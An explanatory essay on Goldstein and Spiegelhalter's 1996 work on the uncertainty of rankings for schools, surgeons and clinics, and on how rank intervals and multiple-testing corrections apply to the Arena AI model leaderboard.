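# Goldstein and Spiegelhalter on the uncertainty of rankings, and what it means for AI model leaderboards

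## What the 1996 paper did and found

A league table is a published list of institutions in order of a performance score. Newspapers print them for schools and hospitals, and leaderboards rank AI models in the same way. Each score is based on a limited number of pupils, patients or trials, so both the score and the resulting rank are uncertain. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) calculated margins of uncertainty for institutions' ranks as well as their scores. For most of the institutions they examined, the margin around the rank was so wide that the rank meant little.

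Harvey Goldstein (1939–2020) held the chair of statistical methods at the Institute of Education in London, and David Spiegelhalter worked at the Medical Research Council's Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge. Goldstein came to the question from schools and Spiegelhalter from medicine, at a time when the British government was publishing figures on both. Gray, Diamond and Steele (2020) recall in their memoir, *Harvey Goldstein*, that school examination results were public by the early 1990s and that the national press turned them into league tables. Official health publications ranked the English regions on many indicators, and the National Health Service gave hospital trusts stars for such things as waiting times.

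Goldstein and Spiegelhalter read their paper to the Royal Statistical Society on 15 November 1995. The society's journal printed it the next year with about thirty pages of discussion, in which officials from the departments responsible for the tables defended the tables. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought comparison was useful when done carefully and did not want to end it, but they objected that readers took small differences for real ones. They called official support for tables of outcomes "misplaced", even when the tables were adjusted, meaning that scores were corrected for influences the institution did not cause, such as pupils' ability on entry.

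### Scores, errors and shrinkage

A surgeon who loses 8 patients in 266 operations has a death rate of 3.0%. With the same skill, the surgeon might lose 5 or 12 of another 266 patients by chance. This chance variation is called sampling error, and the standard error is its typical size, here about one percentage point. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many. A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and the method used to calculate it produces a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

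Goldstein and Spiegelhalter treated last year's students at a school as only one sample, even when the whole year group had sat the examination, because they wanted to learn what an institution does for any future group of students.

To separate the institution from chance they used a multilevel model, which has separate variation for individuals (pupils, patients) and for the institutions they belong to. In its simplest form:

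score = overall mean + institution effect + individual residual

or, for individual i in institution j, yᵢⱼ = β₀ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ. The institution effects uⱼ vary around zero with variance σᵤ², and the individual residuals eᵢⱼ with variance σₑ². In a later review, Goldstein (2013), in *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation*, writes the model with one more term, β₁xᵢⱼ, for a pupil's earlier test score. Adjustment enters the model through terms of this sort.

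The obvious estimate of an institution's effect is the distance between its own average and the overall mean. The multilevel model multiplies that distance by a weight,

w = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²/n),

where n is the number of individuals in the institution. Suppose that the variance between schools is 4 and the variance among pupils is 100. A school with 100 pupils then keeps 80% of its distance from the mean, and a school with 25 pupils keeps half. Statisticians call this shrinkage: the model pulls each institution's estimate towards the overall mean, more strongly where its data are few. An extreme average from a handful of cases probably owes something to luck, and the weight discounts it accordingly.

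Shrinking estimates towards a common average makes sense only if the institutions can be treated as one group. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter stated their default assumption that, after suitable adjustment, "we expect institutions broadly to be similar". Several discussants took up this point. Daphne and Ian Russell objected that Scotland's island health boards differ socially from the mainland ones, so pulling their estimates towards a common average may well bias them. Stephen Senn imagined two schools with the same excellent raw results, one large and one small. Shrinkage would put the small school lower, which is sound as prediction but very easy to present as unfair.

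David Draper wanted evidence that shrinkage improves prediction. He had looked at children's admissions to a Bath hospital from 124 local wards, where 95% intervals from the 1991 data contained the 1992 figure for only about three-quarters of the wards. Shrinkage made no difference, because admissions as a whole had risen by about a fifth. Confidence intervals allow for sampling variation but not for real changes from one year to the next. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter accepted the warning and recommended running any performance indicator for several years to see how stable its predictions are.

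### From scores to ranks

A rank is harder to put an interval around than a score, because it also depends on every other institution's score. By the 1990s, computers were fast enough to estimate these intervals by simulation. The easiest version to follow is in a 1998 paper by Clare Marshall and Spiegelhalter, *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*. They imagine three clinics, A, B and C, with success rates of 4%, 5% and 6%, and 95% intervals of 3% to 5%, 3% to 7% and 3% to 10%.

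For each clinic, the computer draws one plausible true rate from a bell curve around the estimate. The first round gives 4.69%, 6.36% and 7.85%, which leaves the clinics in their original order. The second gives 4.01%, 5.71% and 5.00%, which puts B above C. The computer records the ranks in each of 10,000 rounds. Clinic A comes lowest in 74% of them, in the middle in 17% and top in 9%. Clinic C comes top in 70%, so the apparent winner has a 30% chance of not being the best clinic.

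For a longer table, the full set of percentages is unwieldy. Instead, one can sort an institution's 10,000 simulated ranks from lowest to highest and take the ranks in positions 250 and 9,750. The middle 95% of the simulated ranks lie between these two. This range is called the rank interval, and it gives the ranks that the institution could hold, given the data.

In 1996 Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used 5,000 rounds of simulation. They drew the plausible values with BUGS, a program Spiegelhalter had helped to write, which can draw them either from separate estimates for each institution or from the multilevel model. Thomas Louis of the University of Minnesota pointed out in the discussion of the paper that shrinking the scores first and then ranking them generally gives poor ranks when some estimates are much less certain than others. The simulation avoids this problem by ranking the institutions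 within each round.

### Health boards and surgeons

The first health example compared conception rates among girls aged 13 to 15 across 15 Scottish health boards from 1990 to 1992. The lowest rate was about 3 per 1,000, in the Western Isles, and the highest was about 10 per 1,000, in Tayside. Despite this threefold difference, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter could draw only a few firm conclusions about rank when they estimated each board's rate separately. The Western Isles belonged in the lowest quarter, Highland and Lanark in the lower half, and four boards in the upper half. The other eight could have been in either half.

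Goldstein and Spiegelhalter then applied the multilevel model. The intervals around the rates became narrower, as they should, but the intervals around the ranks became wider, most of all for the Western Isles.

The arithmetic behind this can be checked with figures from Rex Galbraith, a statistician at University College London, who fitted a similar model to the same data. He found an average of 8.37 per 1,000 and a true spread between boards of only 13% of that. The Western Isles had only six conceptions in three years, so shrinkage moves its estimate from 3.1 to about 7.2. Tayside had 208, and its estimate moves only from 10.4 to about 9.9. The gap between the two boards drops from 7.3 to 2.7, while the standard error of the gap drops only from about 1.5 to 1.1. Shrinkage therefore takes the boards from five standard errors apart to about two and a half. For any two institutions of equal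 size, shrinkage multiplies the gap between them by the weight w but its standard error only by the square root of w, which is larger.

The second, more sensitive example used death rates after heart bypass surgery, which New York State published under the surgeons' names following a newspaper's request under the Freedom of Information Act. The state calculated each surgeon's expected death rate from the known risks of their patients. It then divided the actual rate by the expected one and multiplied the result by the state average of 2.99%. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter took the first 17 of the 87 surgeons in the 1993 report and computed intervals for their ranks within that group, with rank 1 for the lowest death rate.

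Galbraith gave these intervals as numbers in the discussion. The surgeon in tenth place, with 8 deaths in 266 operations and an adjusted rate almost exactly at the state average, could have held any rank from 2 to 16. The surgeon in last place had 13 deaths in 222 operations and an interval from 6 to 17. The second-to-last surgeon had a slightly better adjusted rate but many more operations, with 33 deaths in 636, and a narrower interval, from 11 to 17. The evidence against the second-to-last surgeon is therefore stronger than the evidence against the last.

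Using separate estimates for each surgeon, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter could tell which half of the table five surgeons belonged in. After shrinkage they could tell for only two, both in the bottom half. The result does not depend on one piece of software. Ian Langford and Alastair Leyland reran the ranking with two other simulation methods, and both gave the surgeon in tenth place a range of ranks from 2 to 16.

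These widths help explain why 46% of the surgeons in the New York data moved from one half of the list to the other within a single year. Two earlier critics of the scheme had noticed this movement and took it as a sign that the adjustment for patients' risk was faulty. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought no such explanation was necessary, because the order of surgeons with broadly similar performance will change every year, however good the adjustment.

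Some of the discussants were troubled that better estimates should give less certain ranks. Tom Snijders of the University of Groningen found it "striking as well as disturbing". Galbraith granted that one might see this as an argument against shrinkage, "but to my mind it is an argument against ranking". He said that a high rank does not guarantee high performance, and that a typical table has a few institutions that stand out at each end and many in between that nobody can reasonably put in order. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter tended to agree with him. His reading is persuasive as long as the institutions really are comparable, because the separate estimates then give firmer ranks only by counting some of the luck as real difference.

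### A test on fertility clinics

The 1996 examples may have been too easy a test, because teenage conceptions and surgical deaths are rare and the boards and surgeons may not have differed much to begin with. In 1998, Marshall and Spiegelhalter tried the method on a harder case, the official figures on 25,730 treatments at 52 British fertility clinics between April 1994 and March 1995. The clinics' adjusted rates of live births per treatment ran from 4.9% to 23.7%, and 18 clinics differed significantly from the national average, eight below and ten above. Most clinics had treated so many patients that shrinkage hardly changed the results.

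The ranks were slightly more reliable here than in 1996. All 18 unusual clinics fell reliably into the correct half of the table, but only one clinic could be placed confidently in the bottom quarter and only five in the top quarter. A clinic near the middle of the table, with 1,315 treatments, had a rank interval from 15 to 36. The sixth-best clinic, with a success rate of 21.5% on just 82 treatments, might not have belonged in the top half. Another small clinic near the middle, with 68 treatments, could have ranked anywhere from third from the bottom to third from the top.

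Changes in rank from year to year were even less reliable. Of the 47 clinics with figures for two successive years, three had become significantly worse and two significantly better. One clinic fell 22 places after a drop of 4.2 percentage points that chance could explain. But the correlation between the two years' rankings was 0.65, far higher than chance would produce. The table therefore helped distinguish generally strong clinics from weak ones, but it gave very little information about their exact order.

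### The dispute over publication

The officials at the 1995 meeting disputed how much the uncertainty of the figures should matter to a government that publishes them, but none denied that the figures were uncertain. Rosemary Butler of the Department of Health argued that public information must be simple to have any impact. She said that journalists delete subtle footnotes and that the press may turn a modest statement of uncertainty into "these tables are worthless". She thought the tables had worked, since performance had improved in the areas they covered, and that anyone who waited for a perfect indicator would wait for ever.

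John Gardner of the Department for Education and Employment defended raw results, arguing that parents need to know what the average pupil at a school has achieved. In his department's research, about half of parents said the tables were useful for choosing a secondary school, and about a tenth said the tables had a major effect on their choice. Since parents also consider a school's distance, reputation and ethos, he doubted that an interval around one statistic would interest them much. But the department had already accepted the statisticians' case on changes over time. Gardner told the meeting that it had decided, with regret, to leave an index of school improvement out of that year's tables because improvement seemed impossible to measure with the available data.

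In their written reply, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter first challenged Butler's evidence. They knew of no experiment on whether publication improves performance, apart from one still under way in the Netherlands, where a random half of the country's obstetrics clinics would learn how they ranked on interventions such as Caesarean sections. New York's adjusted death rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2.7% after publication began, but two-thirds of the drop came from a rise in the reported severity of patients' illness, and surgery was improving across the United States anyway. They also criticized a rule in the health service's tables that any change of five percentage points was "significant". The tables did not give the number of patients behind each figure, so a reader could not tell a real decline from bad luck. These objections leave Butler's claim unproven but do not show that it is false.

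They were also less pessimistic about the public. A recent official guide to fertility clinics had printed adjusted birth rates with intervals, in larger type than the raw rates, and *The Guardian* had done much the same for the results of A-levels, the examinations that English pupils take at 18. They answered Gardner that a parent wants to know how a child like their own would do at a given school, and a raw average cannot show this when schools admit very different pupils. They proposed an experiment in which a random group of parents would be told about the tables' defects, to see whether their beliefs and choices changed.

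Warnings alone had a mixed record. The Scottish health service had published its hospital figures with confidence intervals and without ranking the hospitals, and had repeatedly cautioned against using the figures to judge quality of care. Stephen Kendrick, one of its statisticians, reported that health staff had largely respected the cautions, but a newspaper had still run the headline "Capital tops death league table". David Bartholomew of the London School of Economics suggested changing the format instead. Publishers could sort institutions into a few ordered classes, as universities do with degrees, and use the uncertainty in the data to set the number and width of the classes. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter liked the idea, and added that publishers could draw the boundaries to minimize the overall chance of putting any two institutions in the wrong order.

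## Intervals for a score, for a pair and for a rank

A head teacher may read a league table to find out how good one school's results are, a parent to find out whether school A is better than school B, and a journalist to find out where school A ranks. Each question needs a different interval, and a reader who uses the wrong one can miss a real difference or see one that is not there.

For a single score, the ordinary 95% confidence interval is enough. Suppose two invented schools, A and B, have average examination scores of 80 and 77, each with a standard error of one point. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so A's runs from 78.0 to 82.0 and B's from 75.0 to 79.0. The schools can be told apart by the usual statistical standard, even though these intervals overlap and many readers would conclude from the overlap that they cannot.

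### Comparing two schools

The overlap misleads because A is unlikely to have had very good luck at the same time as B had very bad luck. If the errors in the two averages are independent, their variances add up, and the standard error of the gap is √(s² + s²) = √2 × s, or about 1.41 points here. Statisticians call a gap significant at the 5% level if two equally good schools would show one that large at most 5% of the time. The gap must then be more than

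1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s.

A and B are 3 points apart, so they differ significantly (p = 0.034, the probability of so large a gap between equal schools).

In 1995 Goldstein and M. J. R. Healy proposed intervals that let a reader make this comparison by eye, and Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used them for schools a year later. If each interval extends a distance h either side of its score, two intervals just touch when the scores are 2h apart. Setting 2h equal to 2.77s gives h = 1.39s. These overlap intervals run from 78.6 to 81.4 for A and from 75.6 to 78.4 for B. They don't overlap, which shows that the schools differ.

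Ordinary 95% intervals for two schools separate only when the gap between their scores exceeds 3.92 times each score's standard error. Two equal schools would show a gap that large in about 6 of 1,000 comparisons, so requiring the intervals to separate means testing at a level of 0.006 instead of 0.05. The overlap interval is too narrow for judging a single score, because a range of 1.39 standard errors either side contains the true value only 83% of the time. Whoever draws the chart has to state which kind of interval it shows.

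The multiplier of 1.39 is correct only when the two standard errors are equal. If one is three times the other, the multiplier for that pair rises to 1.55. No single multiplier is right for every pair in a table of large and small schools, so Goldstein and Healy chose the one that makes the error rate average 5% over all pairs.

Some publishers compare each institution with the overall average instead. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter saw little justification for this, because the average has no special status and the comparison can hide real differences. If the average were 78.5, the ordinary intervals of both A and B would contain it, although A and B differ significantly. Ian Schagen of the National Foundation for Educational Research disagreed in the discussion of the paper. He thought a school's managers learn most from comparing their school with what would be expected of a similar one.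 Both positions are reasonable, since Schagen was thinking of a school trying to improve, while Goldstein and Spiegelhalter were thinking of a parent choosing between two or three nearby schools.

### Ten schools in one authority

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied overlap intervals to the published 1993 and 1994 A-level results of ten non-selective state schools in one local education authority. An A grade counted for 10 points, a B for 8 and so on, and each student's score was the total over all subjects. The schools had between 8 and 81 examination candidates a year, with an average of 44.

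The two-year averages distinguished one weak school from each of the top six, and another from each of the top four. Ten schools make 45 pairs, and the data were not enough to determine the order of the other 35.

Even the ten separated pairs are doubtful. If all the schools were equally good, 45 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average, and one school with poor results by chance can produce several at once. Nicholas Longford of De Montfort University pointed out that the estimated variance between the schools was 4.06 with a standard error of 3.2, so there might be no true differences. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter conceded that their calculation treated this variance as known and so made the intervals somewhat too narrow.

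Goldstein and Spiegelhalter could not separate any pair of schools by their change from 1993 to 1994, because scores varied so much among students (the variance was about 95). At a school with 44 candidates a year, the two-year average has a standard error of about 1.0 point, but the difference between the years has one of about 2.1, because it subtracts one noisy figure from another. The changes at two such schools would have to differ by nearly 6 points for a test to separate them. The model's estimate of the true spread of changes between schools was only about 1.3 points. Goldstein and two colleagues had found the same for trends over as many as five years.

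More data and better adjustment helped only a little. Goldstein and Sally Thomas adjusted the A-level scores of 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges for the students' exam results at age 16. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter drew overlap intervals for 75 of these institutions, chosen at random, and estimated that about two-thirds of all pairs still could not be separated. They thought such a chart could identify a few extreme institutions for closer study but could not justify a judgement about any of them.

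### From pairs to ranks

A competitor's true rank is the place it would hold if the true scores were known. Equal true scores complicate this. If A and B are equally good and both better than C, then A and B could each be first or second, and C is third. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, therefore define the true rank as a set, here {1, 2} for both A and B, because the slightest change in performance could put either of them first. Counting from 1 for the best, the set runs from

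1 + the number of rivals that are truly better

to

the number of competitors − the number of rivals that are truly worse.

Without ties, the two ends are the same number.

Replacing "truly" with "significantly" in both lines gives a rank interval. The statistician Sture Holm described this construction in 2013, and Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) apply it to AI models in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*. They test each model against every other in both directions and count how many are significantly better and how many are significantly worse.

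The tests need a correction, because a competitor with 20 equally good rivals would on average differ "significantly" from one of them by chance alone. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's older method, which keeps the chance of even one false result among K tests below a level α. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To count as significant, the smallest must be no more than α/K, the next no more than α/(K − 1), and so on, and the procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Neuhof and Benjamini allow 2.5% for the search for better rivals and 2.5% for the search for worse ones. If no test gives a false result, every rival counted as better or worse really is, so the interval contains the whole true rank. This happens at least 95% of the time.

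Suppose that two more schools, C and D, score 75 and 70, again with standard errors of one point. Each school now has three rivals, so the limits for its p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.025. The tests are in one direction, so the p-values are half as large as before. When we test whether each rival is worse than A, the p-values are below 0.0001 for D, 0.0002 for C and 0.017 for B. All three are within their limits, so A's only possible rank is 1. When we test whether each rival is better than B, the smallest p-value is again 0.017, for A. This exceeds the limit of 0.0083 for the smallest p-value, so B could still be first. B is significantly better than D but not than C, so its interval runs from 1 to 3. C's interval runs from 2 to 3, and D's only possible rank is 4.

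### One competitor or all of them

The intervals for A and B conflict, because A's includes only first place and B's includes it too. The calculation is still correct, because each interval has only marginal coverage, meaning it contains that one competitor's true rank in at least 95% of repeated samples. This guarantee does not cover several intervals at once, and in a table of 100 competitors up to five intervals could be wrong on average.

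Simultaneous coverage is stricter because it requires all the intervals to be right together in at least 95% of repeated samples. Al Mohamad and colleagues achieve it with a test devised by the statistician John Tukey, which sets one threshold for every pair. If all the competitors were equal, the largest gap between any two would exceed this threshold only 5% of the time. With equal standard errors, the threshold is 3.63s for four competitors and 5.01s for twenty, compared with 2.77s for a single pair chosen in advance. The 3-point gap between A and B no longer exceeds the threshold, so A's interval widens to include second place.

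| School | Score | Ordinary 95% interval | Overlap interval | Rank interval, marginal | Rank interval, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78.0–82.0 | 78.6–81.4 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 77 | 75.0–79.0 | 75.6–78.4 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 75 | 73.0–77.0 | 73.6–76.4 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| D | 70 | 68.0–72.0 | 68.6–71.4 | 4 | 4 |

The guarantee a reader needs depends on how they chose the competitor. A company that already uses an AI model and wants to know that model's rank can rely on marginal coverage. Marginal coverage is not enough for a claim about "the top model", because nobody knew which model that would be until the ranking came out, and the model that comes top has usually had some luck.

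If 20 equally good models have scores with equal, independent errors, the marginal interval for a model named in advance is wrong at most 5% of the time, but the interval for whichever model comes top wrongly rules out last place about 23% of the time. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that marginal coverage does not support a selection made after ranking. A claim about the top model needs simultaneous intervals, and the candidates for first place are then all the competitors whose intervals include rank 1. In the earlier example, these are A and B. A parent who was choosing only between A and B from the start can still conclude that A is better.

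A statistically significant lead may also be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, suggest counting a rival as better only if its lead is significantly larger than a set margin, such as two percentage points of accuracy. The margin has to come from knowledge of the field or from separate data, because the guarantee no longer holds if the margin is picked to suit the results.

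### Where simulated ranks succeed and fail

The rank intervals in the 1996 paper came from simulation instead of tests. An invented example illustrates Thomas Louis's warning against simply sorting the shrunken scores.

Suppose that, after shrinkage, a small school scores 5 points above average with a standard error of 2.8. A large school scores 4.5 points above average with a standard error of 0.5, and four more large schools score 3 points above average with the same standard error. Sorting by shrunken score puts the small school first. In a simulation, the small school beats the leading large school in 57% of rounds, but it falls below any given one of the other four in 24%. Its average rank is 2.4, while the leading large school's is 1.6. Sorting by average rank therefore puts the leading large school first, even though the small school is more likely to be the better of the two.

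Sorting schools uses only the middle of each school's range of plausible values and ignores its width. Louis remarked that using the BUGS software had "saved the day" for the health examples. The school examples avoided this problem anyway because their estimates were about equally certain.

The bootstrap, a common way to simulate ranks, works poorly when competitors are tied. It draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and ranks the competitors again each time. Neuhof and Benjamini tested it on artificial data for 10 or 30 competitors whose true ranks they knew, with intervals meant to cover the true rank 90%, 95% or 98% of the time. When some competitors were tied, the bootstrap intervals covered the true rank in only 66.1% of cases on average, compared with 98.4% for the intervals built from tests. With 30 competitors and a target of 95%, bootstrap coverage under ties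 stayed at about 57% whether each competitor had 10 observations or 200.

The reason is that the simulation starts from the observed scores and so treats a lucky lead as a real one. The intervals would be unreliable even if luck gave no one a lead. If 30 equally good competitors had identical observed scores, each would come first in 1 of 30 simulated rounds, or 3.3%. A 95% interval cuts off the most extreme 2.5% at each end, so each competitor's interval would only just include first place, and a little bad luck would be enough to exclude it. With more than 40 such competitors, no interval would include first place, even though all of them are equally good and so tied for first.

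Exact ties are probably rare among schools or AI models, but near ties are common, and the same problem arises when a competitor is truly first by a very small margin. In the same simulations without ties, the bootstrap performed well, with average coverage of 98.4% and intervals often less than half as wide as those from tests. Tests are therefore safer when many competitors are close together, but they give less precise intervals when competitors are well spread out.

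Al Mohamad and colleagues argue that the 1996 method shares the bootstrap's weakness. Tom Snijders had already asked, in the discussion of the 1996 paper, whether Goldstein and Spiegelhalter would dare to bet 19 to 1 on their 95% intervals. They admitted that nobody had checked how often such intervals contain the true rank, and said they intended to. If the critics are right, the intervals for closely matched surgeons and health boards were too narrow, and the ranks were even less certain than Goldstein and Spiegelhalter claimed.

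## Rank uncertainty on the Arena leaderboard

Arena is a website where people compare the answers of AI models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard is a league table of more than 400 models, with an interval around each model's score and another around its rank. LMSYS, a research collective, launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The site moved to its own web address in September 2024 to become more independent, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

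### Votes and scores

A visitor types in a question, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and then learns which models answered. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each competitor has a single score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

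P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where gap = score of A − score of B.

A 10-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.4%, a 29-point lead to about 54%, and a 400-point lead to 91%, with a tie counted as half a win for each side. Arena chose the scale to resemble chess ratings. The overall level is arbitrary, because adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

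The formula also estimates the gap between models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes, A is about 70 points ahead. If B beats C equally often, A should be about 141 points ahead of C and win 69% of the time. This works only if all the models can be placed on one scale. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) note in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* that real comparisons often break this assumption, because people may prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A.

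In December 2023, Arena replaced the Elo system from chess with the Bradley–Terry model. Elo gives recent results more weight, so the ranking depends on the order of the votes. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports tests in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when all models had about the same number of comparisons. On Arena, that number ranges from 819 to 194,909, and LMArena reweights the data to treat models with few votes fairly.

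### From shared ranks to rank spreads

Arena's older rule for ranks used the 95% confidence intervals around the scores:

rank of M = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above M's.

Models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. But the rule gave an advantage to models with uncertain scores. A model with few votes has a wide interval, so fewer other models have intervals entirely above it.

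In November 2025 Arena replaced shared ranks with two figures. The raw rank is the model's place by score alone. The rank spread runs from the best rank the model could have to the worst:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end.

The best rank is the same as the old shared rank, and the worst rank is new. To reach its best rank, a model would need a true score at the top of its interval, with every rival's at the bottom of theirs. It would fall to its worst rank in the reverse case.

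The text leaderboard of 18 November 2026 had 421 models. Three of them, as Arena listed them, show how much the spreads vary:

| Model | Developer | Raw rank | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1 | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 24 | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |
| Molmo 2 8B | Allen Institute for AI | 265 | 1321 ± 21 | 819 | 225–295 |

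Kimi's interval runs from 1475 to 1495. Eight models have intervals entirely above 1495, so Kimi's best rank is 9. Including those eight, 49 models have intervals that reach above 1475, so its worst rank is 50. (The rounded scores give a worst rank of 49, because one rival's interval ends at exactly 1475.)

Gemini 4 Carbon has almost the same number of votes as Kimi and the same margin of 10 points, but it has 3 possible ranks and Kimi has 42, because only one other model scores within 10 points of Carbon, while 28 others score within 10 points of Kimi. The rank intervals for Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's surgeons were also widest in the crowded middle of the table. Even with 132,181 votes and a margin of 3 points, a Google model in 21st place had possible ranks from 13 to 31.

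Under the older rule, Kimi would have appeared in 9th place, ahead of four models with higher scores and at least ten times as many votes.

A model's rank can also change when the model and its score do not. Four days later, the Arena (2026) leaderboard had six more models, and Molmo 2 8B was 271st. Meta's Muse Wonder gained a point but dropped from third to fourth because Google's new Gemini 4 Neon entered just above it.

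### Forty-five pairs at the top

The top ten models of 18 November make 45 pairs. How many of these pairs differ depends on the rule:

| Rule for separating two models | Lead needed if both scores are ±5 | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test, no correction | 7.1 points | 27 |
| 95% intervals do not overlap | 10 points | 16 |
| 5% test, corrected for 9 rivals | 10 points | 16 |
| 5% test, corrected for 420 rivals | 13.9 points | 12 |
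| 5% test, corrected for all 88,410 pairs | 18 points | 8 |

These counts use Arena's rounded scores, and a few pairs are so close to a threshold that exact figures might move them across it. The counts also treat the errors in different scores as independent, which is only approximate because all the scores come from the same set of votes.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder illustrate the difference. They score 1526 ± 10 and 1511 ± 6, so Carbon leads by 15 points. The intervals overlap because 15 is less than 10 + 6. An uncorrected test requires a lead of only √(10² + 6²) = 11.7 points, so it distinguishes the two models. The simplest correction for nine rivals divides the 5% significance level by nine. This raises the required lead to 16.5 points, which makes the two models indistinguishable again.

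Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap separates the same 16 pairs as correcting for nine rivals. When two scores are equally uncertain, the non-overlap rule is equivalent to testing their difference at the 0.0056 level, which is also 5% divided by nine. Holm's stepwise method is less strict than dividing by nine and would separate a few more pairs.

Correcting for all 420 rivals separates fewer pairs of models because the same 5% risk of a false result is spread over many more tests, including tests of models the reader does not care about.

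Arena's non-overlap rule is too cautious for comparing two models chosen in advance, where the uncorrected test is the right one, but not cautious enough for the whole table. If all the scores were equally uncertain, non-overlap would give simultaneous coverage for up to five models, but not for 421. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, call ranks inferred from separate score intervals "generally invalid" because the resulting intervals can likewise be too wide or too narrow. They start instead from simultaneous intervals for the gap between each pair of models.

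At the top of the November table, the choice makes little practical difference. Three models have spreads that include first place: Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder. The correction for all 88,410 pairs adds only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. No rule in the table separates Carbon from Argon, which is 4 points behind. Other leaderboards may be less reliable at identifying the best model. *The Leaderboard Lottery* ran tests on data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy on fixed questions, and found that the reported winner was the best model at most 58% of the time.

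Rank spreads are also easy to misread. Arena's announcement calls two models tied if their spreads overlap, and by that standard only 4 of the 45 pairs would count as different. Muse Wonder's spread (1–8) overlaps with that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (4–20), but their score intervals (1505–1517 and 1493–1501) do not overlap. A model's spread reflects uncertainty about every other model, and most of that uncertainty is irrelevant when comparing two models.

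### The link to the 1996 paper

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's paper is connected to AI rankings through later research on rank intervals. Avelar Menendez and colleagues cite it among earlier uses of rankings, and Chatzi and colleagues list it among work on intervals for individual ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini do not cite it, but they build on Al Mohamad and colleagues, who criticized Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's method. Spiegelhalter does not appear to have written about AI rankings. The nearest thing is a 2025 episode of Metacast's podcast *The Story*, in which he talked about AI and the uncertainty of its future development.

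Human votes are expensive, so developers often ask a strong AI model to judge answers instead. Chatzi and colleagues compared human votes from Chatbot Arena with the judgements of three AI models, and found that rank intervals based on an AI judge alone often disagreed with human preferences. In their method, the AI judges a large number of answers and people judge a small part of them. The method uses the human votes to estimate the error in the AI judge's win rates, then corrects the rates and widens the intervals accordingly. The resulting intervals were more likely to contain the ranks that human voters would give.

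### What more votes can settle

The schools in the 1996 paper had between 8 and 81 examination candidates a year. They could not add candidates to make their averages more precise, and the next year's results would come from a new cohort at a school that might have changed. Arena, by contrast, can keep collecting votes on the same version of a model for as long as the developer makes it available. By 22 November 2026 it had 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Each vote involves two models, so this is an average of about 43,000 votes per model, roughly a thousand times the average number of candidates at those schools.

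The models also differ far more, relative to the errors in their scores, than the schools or surgeons did. The middle half of the models score between about 1271 and 1436. With so much real variation, the multilevel model's shrinkage weight would be above 0.99 even for Molmo 2 8B, so shrinkage would hardly change the scores. Readers can therefore use Arena's table to tell strong models from weak ones with some confidence. By the formula, Gemini 4 Carbon should beat Molmo 2 8B in 76% of votes.

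Models with adjacent ranks are harder to separate, because margins of error shrink slowly as votes accumulate. In the November table, Argon had nearly five times as many votes as Carbon, but its margin of error was still half of Carbon's. The models in fifth to eighth place had scores of 1504, 1503, 1502 and 1501. To show that two models really differ by one point, Arena would need at least 800,000 votes for each. With a one-point difference, the better model would win only 50.1% of the time.

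A lead may also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two swapped the top two models, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

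The two-vote result mainly shows that the leaders were almost tied, which an interval would also have shown. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Arena's older rule, which let models with overlapping intervals share first place. Deleting 29 votes, or 0.05%, brought another model into the top group. Any rule with a sharp boundary will have some models close to it, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The ranking was much more stable when the researchers deleted votes at random instead of choosing which to remove. With 1% of the votes deleted this way, the top model kept its place in 77 of 100 trials.

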